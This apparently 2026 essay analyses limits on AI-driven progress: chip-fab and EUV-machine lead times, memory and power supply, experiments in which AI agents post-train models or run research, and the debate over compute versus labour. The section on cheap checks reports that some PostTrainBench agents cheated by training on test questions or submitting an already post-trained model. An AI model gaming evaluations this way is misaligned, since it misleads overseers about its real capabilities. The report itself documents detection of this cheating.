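Epoch estimates that American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about 2.5 years on average to construct, and it expected TSMC's in Arizona to take about three. The remaining time goes to planning, permits, installing machines and raising the yield.

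Let $p$ be the time for planning and permits, $b$ for construction, $m$ for the delivery of machines ordered when construction starts, and $r$ for installation and reaching a good yield. The whole project then takes

$$T = p + \max(b, m) + r.$$

Epoch estimates that lithography equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver and a complete fab upgrade takes about two years, so $m = 1.5$ and $r = 0.5$ are reasonable values. With $b = 2.5$, planning and permits would have to take about 1.5 years for the total to reach 4.5 years, the middle of Epoch's range. This split is only illustrative, but it shows where AI could and could not save time.

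If AI made planning instant and governments issued permits at once, the project would take three years. If builders also worked twice as fast, it would take two years rather than 1.75, because the building would be ready before the machines arrived. Even overnight construction would not shorten the project further. That would require faster machine delivery, installation or yield improvement.

Permits are the clearest example of a delay with no physical cause. US federal environmental reviews took around 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, longer than it took to build a typical fab. That average covers all kinds of projects, many of them unlike fabs. Epoch expects reviews to matter less in the current political climate, and a company can also apply for permits before it has raised the money.

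TSMC builds advanced fabs in both Taiwan and Arizona, so comparing its schedules would be the best way to measure how much time the location adds. But a slow start in Arizona could also reflect the difficulty of transferring skills there.

Data centre schedules can differ widely within one country. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, planned to have 1.2 gigawatts at its site in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began. Epoch estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, which is over 1.5 gigawatts. The two periods may not start at the same point, and Hyperion is somewhat larger, but it is hard to see what physical difference would make it take more than twice as long.

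### Lithography machines and the mirrors inside them

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 and planned to add 30% for 2027. It was also investigating another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. (The figures leave out the newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns and which ASML still makes in very small numbers.)

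The Samsung engineer's yearly figure for ASML's output is therefore the correct one of the two. Going from 65 to 110 machines would be a 1.7-fold increase, well short of the tripling that would change the engineer's mind.

ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*. heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes ASML's slow growth in output partly to its dependence on two of them, the German companies Trumpf and Zeiss. Trumpf makes the powerful laser that turns droplets of tin into a plasma, which gives off the EUV light. Mirrors made by Zeiss carry this light to the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it.

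Zeiss seems to be the tighter limit. ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits its output of lithography machines (James, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, 2026). No other company supplies the optics for these machines. A single mirror takes several months to make, according to *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026), and Zeiss then measures its surface to a fraction of a nanometre in a vacuum chamber weighing more than 150 tonnes. The main optical unit of a High-NA machine has over 40,000 parts.

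Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work at Oberkochen, in southern Germany. It broke ground in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building in July 2026. That building contains offices, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026), so Zeiss will not make mirrors there. The other buildings are due to open in stages.

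By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss's chip-equipment business €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for future optics, so a lack of money does not explain the four years very well.

Caution explains the slow growth in the supply of lithography machines better than construction times do. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to fall below 2025's, which came to €32.7 billion. By April 2026 it was forecasting €36 billion to €40 billion, and by October €44 billion to €45 billion. Some of the increase comes from more expensive machines and from upgrades, but ASML also found a way to make almost 50% more EUV machines than the year before, without waiting for Zeiss to finish its new site.

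The older immersion machines, which print coarser layers, are an even clearer case. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that few had shipped in the first half of 2026 because ASML had Zeiss prepare in 2025 for far fewer than customers ended up wanting. Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), also records that he expected to make up much of the shortfall in the second half. The shortage came from a poor forecast, and he expected the supply chain to correct much of it in months rather than years.

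Fouquet said on the same call that ASML could achieve both 30% increases in its existing cleanrooms. One way is to assemble machines faster, and ASML plans to cut assembly time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If assembly space were the only limit, the same space could then produce 38% to 47% more machines. That is enough for the first increase but not for both, which together come to 69%. The rest would have to come from further gains in output from the same space, and Zeiss would have to raise its own output to match.

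Chipmakers can also process more wafers with each machine. The 30% increase for 2027 should add about 45% more wafer capacity than this year's machines, according to Dassen, because ASML will ship faster models. One recent model raised throughput from 160 wafers an hour to 230, and the next, due in early 2027, should reach 260. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. AI engineers could help soonest by making machines faster, since a better design or better control software does not need a new building. A fab's output will rise by less if its other machines cannot keep pace.

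In July, Fouquet thought the planned capacity would meet demand, though he warned that demand was still changing. Three months later, ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not be enough and it was looking for ways to exceed the second 30%. Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Since orders had nearly filled ASML's 2027 capacity by July 2026, a chipmaker that decides on a new fab now may wait longer than the 18 months assumed above.

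### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips, the same basic kind that ordinary computers use. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging limited AI chip production more than the supply of wafers did.

Memory is still scarce in 2026. Fouquet told analysts that tight supply had driven up the prices of high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, and that memory makers were planning several very large fabs that would open in phases over the coming years. ASML expected its sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026. ASML's largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least the end of 2028.

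The two kinds of memory compete for the same wafers. When ordinary memory became very profitable, some manufacturers shifted part of their production towards it, so a laboratory that wants more AI chips is bidding against makers of phones and laptops. Memory makers also compete with foundries such as TSMC for EUV machines. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, and their newest processes use EUV light for more layers than earlier ones. Relieving the memory shortage will therefore use EUV machines that could otherwise have made processors.

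Packaging should be easier to expand. The wiring that joins chips in a package is far coarser than the wiring inside them, so packaging plants do not have to wait for EUV machines. ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging in 2025 and claims it is up to four times as productive as existing ones. That figure covers only one step, so buyers cannot infer from it when enough packaging capacity will be available.

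The electricity needed for a large training run is small relative to total American generating capacity, but it is difficult to deliver that much power to one place. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts if the trend continued, some 200 times as much as Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. That is half a percent of the roughly 1,200 gigawatts that American power plants can generate. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said at the time that there were sites for a 1-gigawatt data centre but that it would be hard to find one for 5 gigawatts.

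By the same estimate, a developer paying for new gas or solar plants would need three to five years. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Laboratories can avoid part of this wait by spreading a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. Epoch estimated that the largest developer could get between 2 and 45 gigawatts this way by 2030, a range too wide to help much in predicting whether power will be short.

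Cost is unlikely to stop power supply from growing. Epoch expected the power infrastructure for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Regulation may be a bigger obstacle. Amazon bought a data-centre campus next to a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant that was already running in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 megawatts. Two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid.

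Epoch predicted that power would limit training first, followed by chip manufacturing. ASML's statements show that chip manufacturing is now a limit, at least for chipmakers' expansion plans, but not whether power is a tighter limit.

### Whether enough demand could shorten the wait

Lead times have so far reflected normal business conditions, in which companies compare bids, wait for permits and avoid building more than they can sell. If chips became valuable enough, governments and companies could order everything at once, pay for several approaches in parallel and accept waste. Capable AI could coordinate thousands of suppliers better than people do. Cotra's view that physical bottlenecks would delay automation by no more than a couple of years depends on a speed-up of this kind. Epoch accepts that a national crash programme could shorten lead times, but expects them to remain long enough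 to slow the growth of computing power.

The American synthetic rubber industry of the Second World War is a good test of how fast industry can grow, because the country badly needed rubber and buyers were certain. It took four years to build, about as long as Epoch allows for a new leading-edge fab today. Urgent demand can produce a great deal of capacity within a few years, but this case gives no reason to expect it within a few months.

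Solar power is an example of a long peacetime boom. Installed capacity grew 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010, according to Epoch's 2024 study, which multiplies to about 38-fold over nine years. ASML's EUV output grew at nearly that rate in 2026, but the company plans slower growth for the next two years. Many companies could make solar panels, and a new one could start with a small factory, whereas no company can enter the market for EUV mirrors that way.

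The best recent evidence that data centres can be built quickly is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok 3 model. xAI finished it in 122 days, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. A project of that size usually takes about two years, which shows that much of the normal schedule is avoidable. But the chips came from fabs that already existed. If every laboratory had tried to do the same at the same time, most would have had to wait for TSMC to make more chips.

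Oberkochen is the opposite case, with a single supplier, wealthy customers and four years between breaking ground and the first move-in. It doesn't show how quickly an urgent project could be finished, because ASML was still planning for modest demand three years into construction. Zeiss might have opened the site sooner if orders had been at their 2026 level when work began. How much sooner depends partly on how fast it could expand mirror production, which requires skilled staff and special measuring equipment as well as floor space.

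Under very strong demand, ASML's present plan would raise its annual output of EUV machines 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2028, a doubling about every 2.3 years. Because the machines are also getting faster, the wafer capacity that ASML adds each year might double in a little under two years. That is still slower than the doubling time of a year or less that proponents of an industrial explosion expect from fully automated industry. The total number of machines in fabs also grows more slowly than annual output.

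ASML's decision on 2028 will be a useful test of what limits production, because it now knows that 110 machines will be too few. If it could ship close to 195, three times this year's output, Zeiss's mirrors would have been a much weaker limit than ASML's annual report suggests, and most of the delay would have come from cautious orders. If it stays near 110 even though customers are asking for more and ASML is willing to pay its suppliers in advance, the remaining delay is probably in making the optics and machines.

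## How much of training a large model AI agents can do

Nearly all the work of training a large model takes place on computers, so AI agents could take it over without better robots. They can already post-train small models and speed up short training runs without help, but nobody appears to have published an experiment in which agents ran a frontier training run.

### What goes wrong in a large run

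The chips in a large training run have to combine their results after each batch of data before any of them can continue, so one broken part can stop thousands of chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, over 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

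Even so, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The training software regularly saved a copy of the model, and after most failures the run restarted automatically from the last copy. So conventional software could already handle most breakdowns before AI agents were much use, although technicians still had to replace broken parts.

Faults that do not stop the run are harder to deal with. A defective chip may return a wrong number without crashing, and the error then spreads when the chips combine their results. Meta's log lists six interruptions from such silent errors. Sometimes the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The spike may fade by itself or be the first sign of lasting damage, so engineers have to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier copy of the model. Going back wastes the computing time used since that copy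 was saved.

Small tests miss some bugs because certain code runs only when a model is too large for one chip. A bug of this kind led Hugging Face to restart training its 3-billion-parameter model.

A training run without faults can still produce a poor model, and its developers may find out late. Quick tests of a half-finished model are unreliable, so an engineer who changes the data mixture halfway through may wait weeks to learn whether the change helped, and can rarely afford a second full run for comparison.

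Published experiments provide little evidence of how agents would handle any of this. The largest of the training experiments below used 32 chips, too few to produce many of the faults that occur with thousands.

### Post-training small models

The best evidence on agents comes from post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours with one Nvidia H100 chip. The agent had to find its own data and write the training code without human help. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven tests, in subjects from mathematics and programming to health advice.

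In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to program. It found a public dataset, filtered out problems that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later, the training hit a time limit at 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and ran another round of training. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The agent recovered well, but a careful engineer would have estimated the first run's length before starting it.

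Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. The table compares them with the scores of the official versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base and official scores each system closed.

| System | Average score (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
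| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in a specialised research system | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official versions | 51.1 | 100% |

The comparison favours the agents in one way, because they train a separate model for each test, while an official version has to be good at everything. This helps explain some of their wins, such as when an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agents had only ten chip-hours, while official post-training uses thousands.

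The specialised system in the table comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which identifies two problems with ordinary agents. They tend to keep adjusting their first strategy instead of trying another, and they change several things at once, so they cannot tell which change helped. TrainExplorer has agents choose strategies from a library of over 300 research papers and change only one component per experiment. With the same underlying model, it changed strategy more often than the ordinary agent Claude Code (a rate of 37.5% against 9.5%) and scored higher (39.0 against 31.7).

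Other researchers have added structure around existing models, such as tools for producing data or fixed procedures for planning and logging. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train a model to do this work without the extra structure.

### Four agents and one general model

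*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, had to turn the base model Qwen3-4B into a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. Each agent had eight chips. They could use public data but not a stronger model as a teacher.

After 104 hours, the agents' model averaged 67.3 on the six tests they could see and 48.2 on six similar tests they did not know existed. The developer's non-reasoning version, released in July 2025, scored 66.5 and 47.9, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. The whole effort cost about $11,800, including about $1,100 for the agents' own computing.

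One agent solved a problem that many human researchers would have recognized. Its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always had to choose the most likely next word, as it did in most of the tests. Reinforcement learning did not help, because the practice answers included some randomness and so rarely fell into loops. The agent noticed this, stopped the run and had the model generate about a quarter of the practice answers without randomness. Loops on its validation questions fell from 86 to 18, and its score on the visible tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Within six hours, the other three agents were using the same fix.

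The averages don't show that the agents' model was well ahead on tasks with many steps but behind in mathematics and logic. The developer's best reasoning version scored 80.5 and 63.0. Much of the public training data also came from stronger models that the agents were not allowed to call, so the agents relied on those models indirectly.

People had a smaller role than in ordinary research, but they prepared a lot beforehand. They built the system that ran the jobs, supplied working starter code for the main training methods, chose the tests and wrote the one-sentence goal. During the run, an operator replaced lost machines and gave no research advice, but almost 16 hours in, the operator sent one important message saying that only the team's best model would count. The agents exchanged models for the first time 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several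 agents.

Progress slowed sharply after the first day. The agents reached a score of about 60 for $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. All four chose the same main dataset within the first hour. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and the two alternatives they later tried did worse. They were also poor at checking whether the answers in their data were right. One agent noted that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter, but never ran it.

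Cotra predicted that AI research without people would get stuck within weeks. The slowdown looks like a small version of this, but it is weak evidence, because a 4-billion-parameter model can improve only so much and human teams also find the last few points hard to gain.

### Making small training runs faster

Developers can also ask agents to train the same model in less computing time. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 19 past records from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents received the previous record-holder's code and had to reproduce the next improvement. They struggled even with detailed hints.

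Anthropic has tested successive models on a simpler version of the task, speeding up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Clark reports an average speed-up of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Clark does not report how far a person would get with more time, so the speed-up of 52 times cannot be converted into days of human work.

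*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a broader successor to these tests. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra started from a program that trains a small model for ten minutes. They had up to 100 experiments to improve each of nine measures, such as training time, memory use or number of parameters. The model's quality had to stay above a threshold set slightly below the original's. The best system using Opus 5 cut the time needed to reach that threshold from 600 seconds to 210. Others reduced the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million, and peak memory from 44 gibibytes to less than 0.4.

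Some of the discoveries still worked when training ran longer than the original ten minutes. In a new search, the system could combine earlier ideas to improve the model's quality. The resulting program, trained for an hour, had a lower prediction error than the original program with the same amount of data. This is more useful than a trick that only improves the result on one benchmark, but an hour of training on a small model is very far from a frontier run, and engineers cannot assume that such gains will carry over.

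A simple procedure that tried one change at a time and kept improvements came second overall with both models, so elaborate systems were not always better. This suggests that much of the progress in this area comes from stronger models and quick feedback.

### Research without a score

Much AI research starts without a number to improve. A researcher has to turn a vague question into experiments, decide what would count as an answer and recognise when an approach is hopeless. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the leading conference NeurIPS and asked an agent to write its own paper on it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

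The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and full web access. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental change of direction after that. They spent less than half of their model-use budget. AI reviewers had already warned them about many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

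Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of model or software probably doesn't fully explain them.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who help lead the project, expect AI to spread slowly. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. But the reviewers in this test knew the questions far better than ordinary reviewers do, and the scores they gave were not close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

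### What the laboratories measure

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic can observe agents working on real frontier models. But their figures are harder to check, and each company uses its own definitions.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

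By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day its research staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at public prices. These figures measure how much the company uses agents, but a long-running agent may accomplish very little. Success rates are more informative, and an AI classifier judged that agents became more successful between January and July 2026 at several levels of task difficulty.

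People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If half of such tasks needed no intervention, only about one in 1,000 projects consisting of ten such tasks in a row would finish without any help ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). This probably understates what agents could do alone, since some interventions may have been minor or unnecessary. The share of tasks with interventions also covers six months of older models as well as the newest ones.

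OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Coding remained important, and the agents did much more technical support and monitoring of training runs than in January. Some internal teams noticed fewer researchers coming to their help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. People still set priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model.

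In its September 2026 index, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, but found no measured part of the work to be fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's intervention rate counts help on individual tasks, while Anthropic's 26% is a judgement about who leads the work, so the two cannot be compared directly.

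In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, gentic.news reports. Such estimates can be far off, and they cover what people achieve together with AI, so they cannot show how much AI could do without them.

### Why cheap checks matter so much

In the experiments so far, agents have done best when they could test their work quickly and cheaply. Redwood Research gives two reasons for this. Developers can train models heavily on tasks that a program can score. An agent working on such a task can also keep testing and correcting its work, so a bad decision usually wastes only a little time. If the agent cannot tell that something is wrong, a mistake may spoil all the work that follows.

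This also affects how to read time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's estimate of the horizon at 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's later finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

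These hours apply to one set of tasks, and half the attempts at tasks of these lengths still fail. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that horizons were roughly 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas. It expected horizons on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies to be a half to a third as long as METR's. The model with the 12-hour horizon would then have a horizon of about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second.

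An agent that learns by trial and error could not afford many mistakes in full-scale training runs, because they are expensive to check. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agents ran 500 jobs on chips that would have cost about $10,800 to rent, or about $22 a job including the tests. A reinforcement-learning job typically took 1.6 hours, and a full test took another 26 minutes. At the same rental price, one day on the 16,384 chips in Meta's log would cost about $1.4 million, as much as 60,000 of those jobs.

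Redwood Research gives a related reason why optimising a full-scale run is still hard to automate. Some changes make training faster but slightly alter what the model learns. For example, chips can spend less time waiting if they work from slightly outdated copies of the model. Only an expensive experiment can show whether the time saved is worth any loss of quality. Agents can write much of the code for such a change and test it on a small model, but those tests do not settle whether to use the change on the large one.

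A check that is easy to run must also be reliable. In the PostTrainBench experiments, some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect this and gave cheating runs the base model's score. Noise can also mislead an agent that tries many options and keeps the one with the highest score. The agents in the Athanor experiment noticed this and repeated their tests on 23 promising models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

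Ease of checking cannot explain every difference. Mathematics contest answers are as easy to check as function calls, yet the system in *TrainExplorer* beat the official models at function calls but scored only 11% on the mathematics test, compared with their 29%. Some abilities are harder to teach a small model in ten hours. The experiments also used different AI models, so the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found with Opus 4.8 might be less severe with the newer Opus 5.5.

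### Whether people will keep choosing the research

Choosing what to study may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. It can take months to see that a choice was good, and there are few clear examples for a model to learn from. Redwood Research thinks AI judgement is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks, partly because judgement learned in one field does not transfer well to another. In early 2026, Redwood expected AI to need at least several more years to match the best researchers at getting results from expensive experiments.

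The narrow search by the four post-training agents supports the same conclusion. They were copies of one model and started with the same ideas, so adding more of them might have produced more experiments without much more variety. Human researchers at a laboratory have different training and often disagree about what is promising, which may keep them from all making the same mistake, although the field's long neglect of neural networks shows that people can do this too.

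Clark accepts that AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas but doubts that it needs to. In his view, the field usually advances when people enlarge a working system, find what breaks and fix it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If he is right, agents with ordinary judgement could keep improving AI, though more slowly than they would with better ideas. Redwood Research similarly thinks that fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up research considerably.

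Agents may also be getting better at smaller choices. Anthropic compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because a person has already set the goal and the model has much of the relevant evidence.

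Better tools could make up for some of the remaining weakness. The library of papers in *TrainExplorer* led agents to try more strategies. When Chen and colleagues set nine goals, agents produced 32 findings in nine broad areas, including one close to an idea human researchers had recently published. People chose those goals, but an AI system could try many more and keep those that gave useful results. How far such trial and error could replace good judgement depends on how much computing power is available for failed experiments.

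Research direction therefore seems unlikely to remain a single, permanent exception. Agents will probably take over choices whose results appear within hours before those whose results take months. Decisions that commit most of a laboratory's computing power would come last, since the laboratory makes few of them and learns slowly from each.

People could keep making those last choices without remaining central to the rest of the work. If a few researchers direct thousands of agents, losing the agents may hurt progress more than losing the researchers, which is how Cotra defines parity. But the agents would not reach supremacy while the researchers' choices were still better than their own.

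A more demanding shadow evaluation could test whether they are. Agents and researchers would each choose a question and receive the same budget, and experts would judge the finished work without knowing who had done it. Organisers would have to publish every attempt, because an agent that produces 100 papers may get one accepted by luck.

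## Whether computing power limits AI research more than labour does

AI agents that chose research projects as well as people do would still need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory could run millions of these agents, but if its research compute (the computing power it spends on experiments) stayed the same, they would have to share it. AI might then improve a hundred times faster than today, or only twice as fast. If progress were a hundred times faster, a laboratory could make decades of progress before a fab ordered today had opened. If it were only twice as fast, a shortage of chips would soon hold research back, and the long lead times for fabs and lithography machines would slow it down too.

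### How fixed compute can set a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution constant:

$$Y = \left[aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right]^{1/r}.$$

Here $Y$ is the speed at which AI software improves, $K$ is research compute, and $L$ is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. All three equal 1 today. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour at today's levels. The exponent $r$ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and lower values mean less easily. If $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, then $r = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the returns to research, for which the earlier model of software improving itself used the same letter.)

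Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If $r$ is negative, $L^r$ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so

$$Y \to a^{1/r}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $r = -0.2$, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so progress could never be more than 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers the laboratory added. If $r$ is above zero, there is no ceiling because $L^r$ keeps growing as labour is added. If $r$ is exactly zero, the formula becomes $Y = K^aL^{1-a}$, which also has no ceiling, but each further gain in speed takes a lot of labour.

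The table gives the speed of progress relative to today, with compute fixed and $a = 0.5$.

| $r$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends heavily on $a$. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending. With $a = 2/3$ and $r = -0.2$, the ceiling drops from 32 to about 7.6.

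### Why Davidson thinks the limit is weak

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson treats this formula as the most precise version of the case against rapid self-improvement, but argues that it proves little. Economists' estimates of $r$ in other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100 when $a = 0.5$. One estimate for American manufacturing gives a ceiling of about 6.

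Davidson doubts that these numbers carry over to AI. They come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The numbers also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson adds that AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades.

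The estimates also cover only the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The survey is very small, but it seems right that better researchers would speed up progress, because they can design experiments that answer the question with less compute, or stop hopeless ones early.

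Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would make a laboratory's progress less than 10 times as fast, and somewhat hard to believe that they would make it less than 30 times as fast. He infers that $r$ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But this derives $r$ from a guess about the maximum speed, which is what $r$ was meant to help estimate. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

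Compute could matter fairly early even within Davidson's range. In the table, 1,000 times the labour makes progress 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0, although Davidson regards the choice between these values as unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

Another argument is that when software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, because each needs half the compute. Doubling both $K$ and $L$ in the formula doubles $Y$ whatever the value of $r$, so the ceiling would rise as fast as the software improved.

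A sceptic can answer that researchers learn too little from small experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute in a laboratory's largest training run. If the laboratory's chips and the size of that run stay fixed, better software makes each experiment more powerful but does not let the laboratory run more of them. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near the scale of the largest runs has fallen over the past ten years. Yet algorithmic progress, he says, has not slowed. He also thinks researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller experiments.

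There may be several other ways to improve AI, such as writing better software around an existing model, and Davidson points out that only one of them has to avoid being limited by computing power. This supports his argument, but it doesn't show how much each could improve AI before its own easy gains ran out.

### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI laboratories instead of factories. They gathered 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. The more a laboratory shifts towards compute when computing gets cheaper, the more easily compute must be able to replace labour.

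The paper's two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, or $r \approx 0.6$, which means no ceiling. Counting experiments near the frontier gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. With the wider of the paper's two error estimates, the top of a 95% range would be an elasticity of about 0.72, which with $a = 0.5$ still means a ceiling of only about 6.

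An example shows why the answer depends on how compute is measured. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a unit of compute falls tenfold, and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment using 1% of the largest run's compute then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as these four did. If compute is measured in raw units, they are moving money towards the input that got cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if it is measured in near-frontier experiments, they are spending more on the input that got more expensive, which suggests that labour could not replace it.

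The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assume that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, although it is one of the inputs whose effects the second estimate is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

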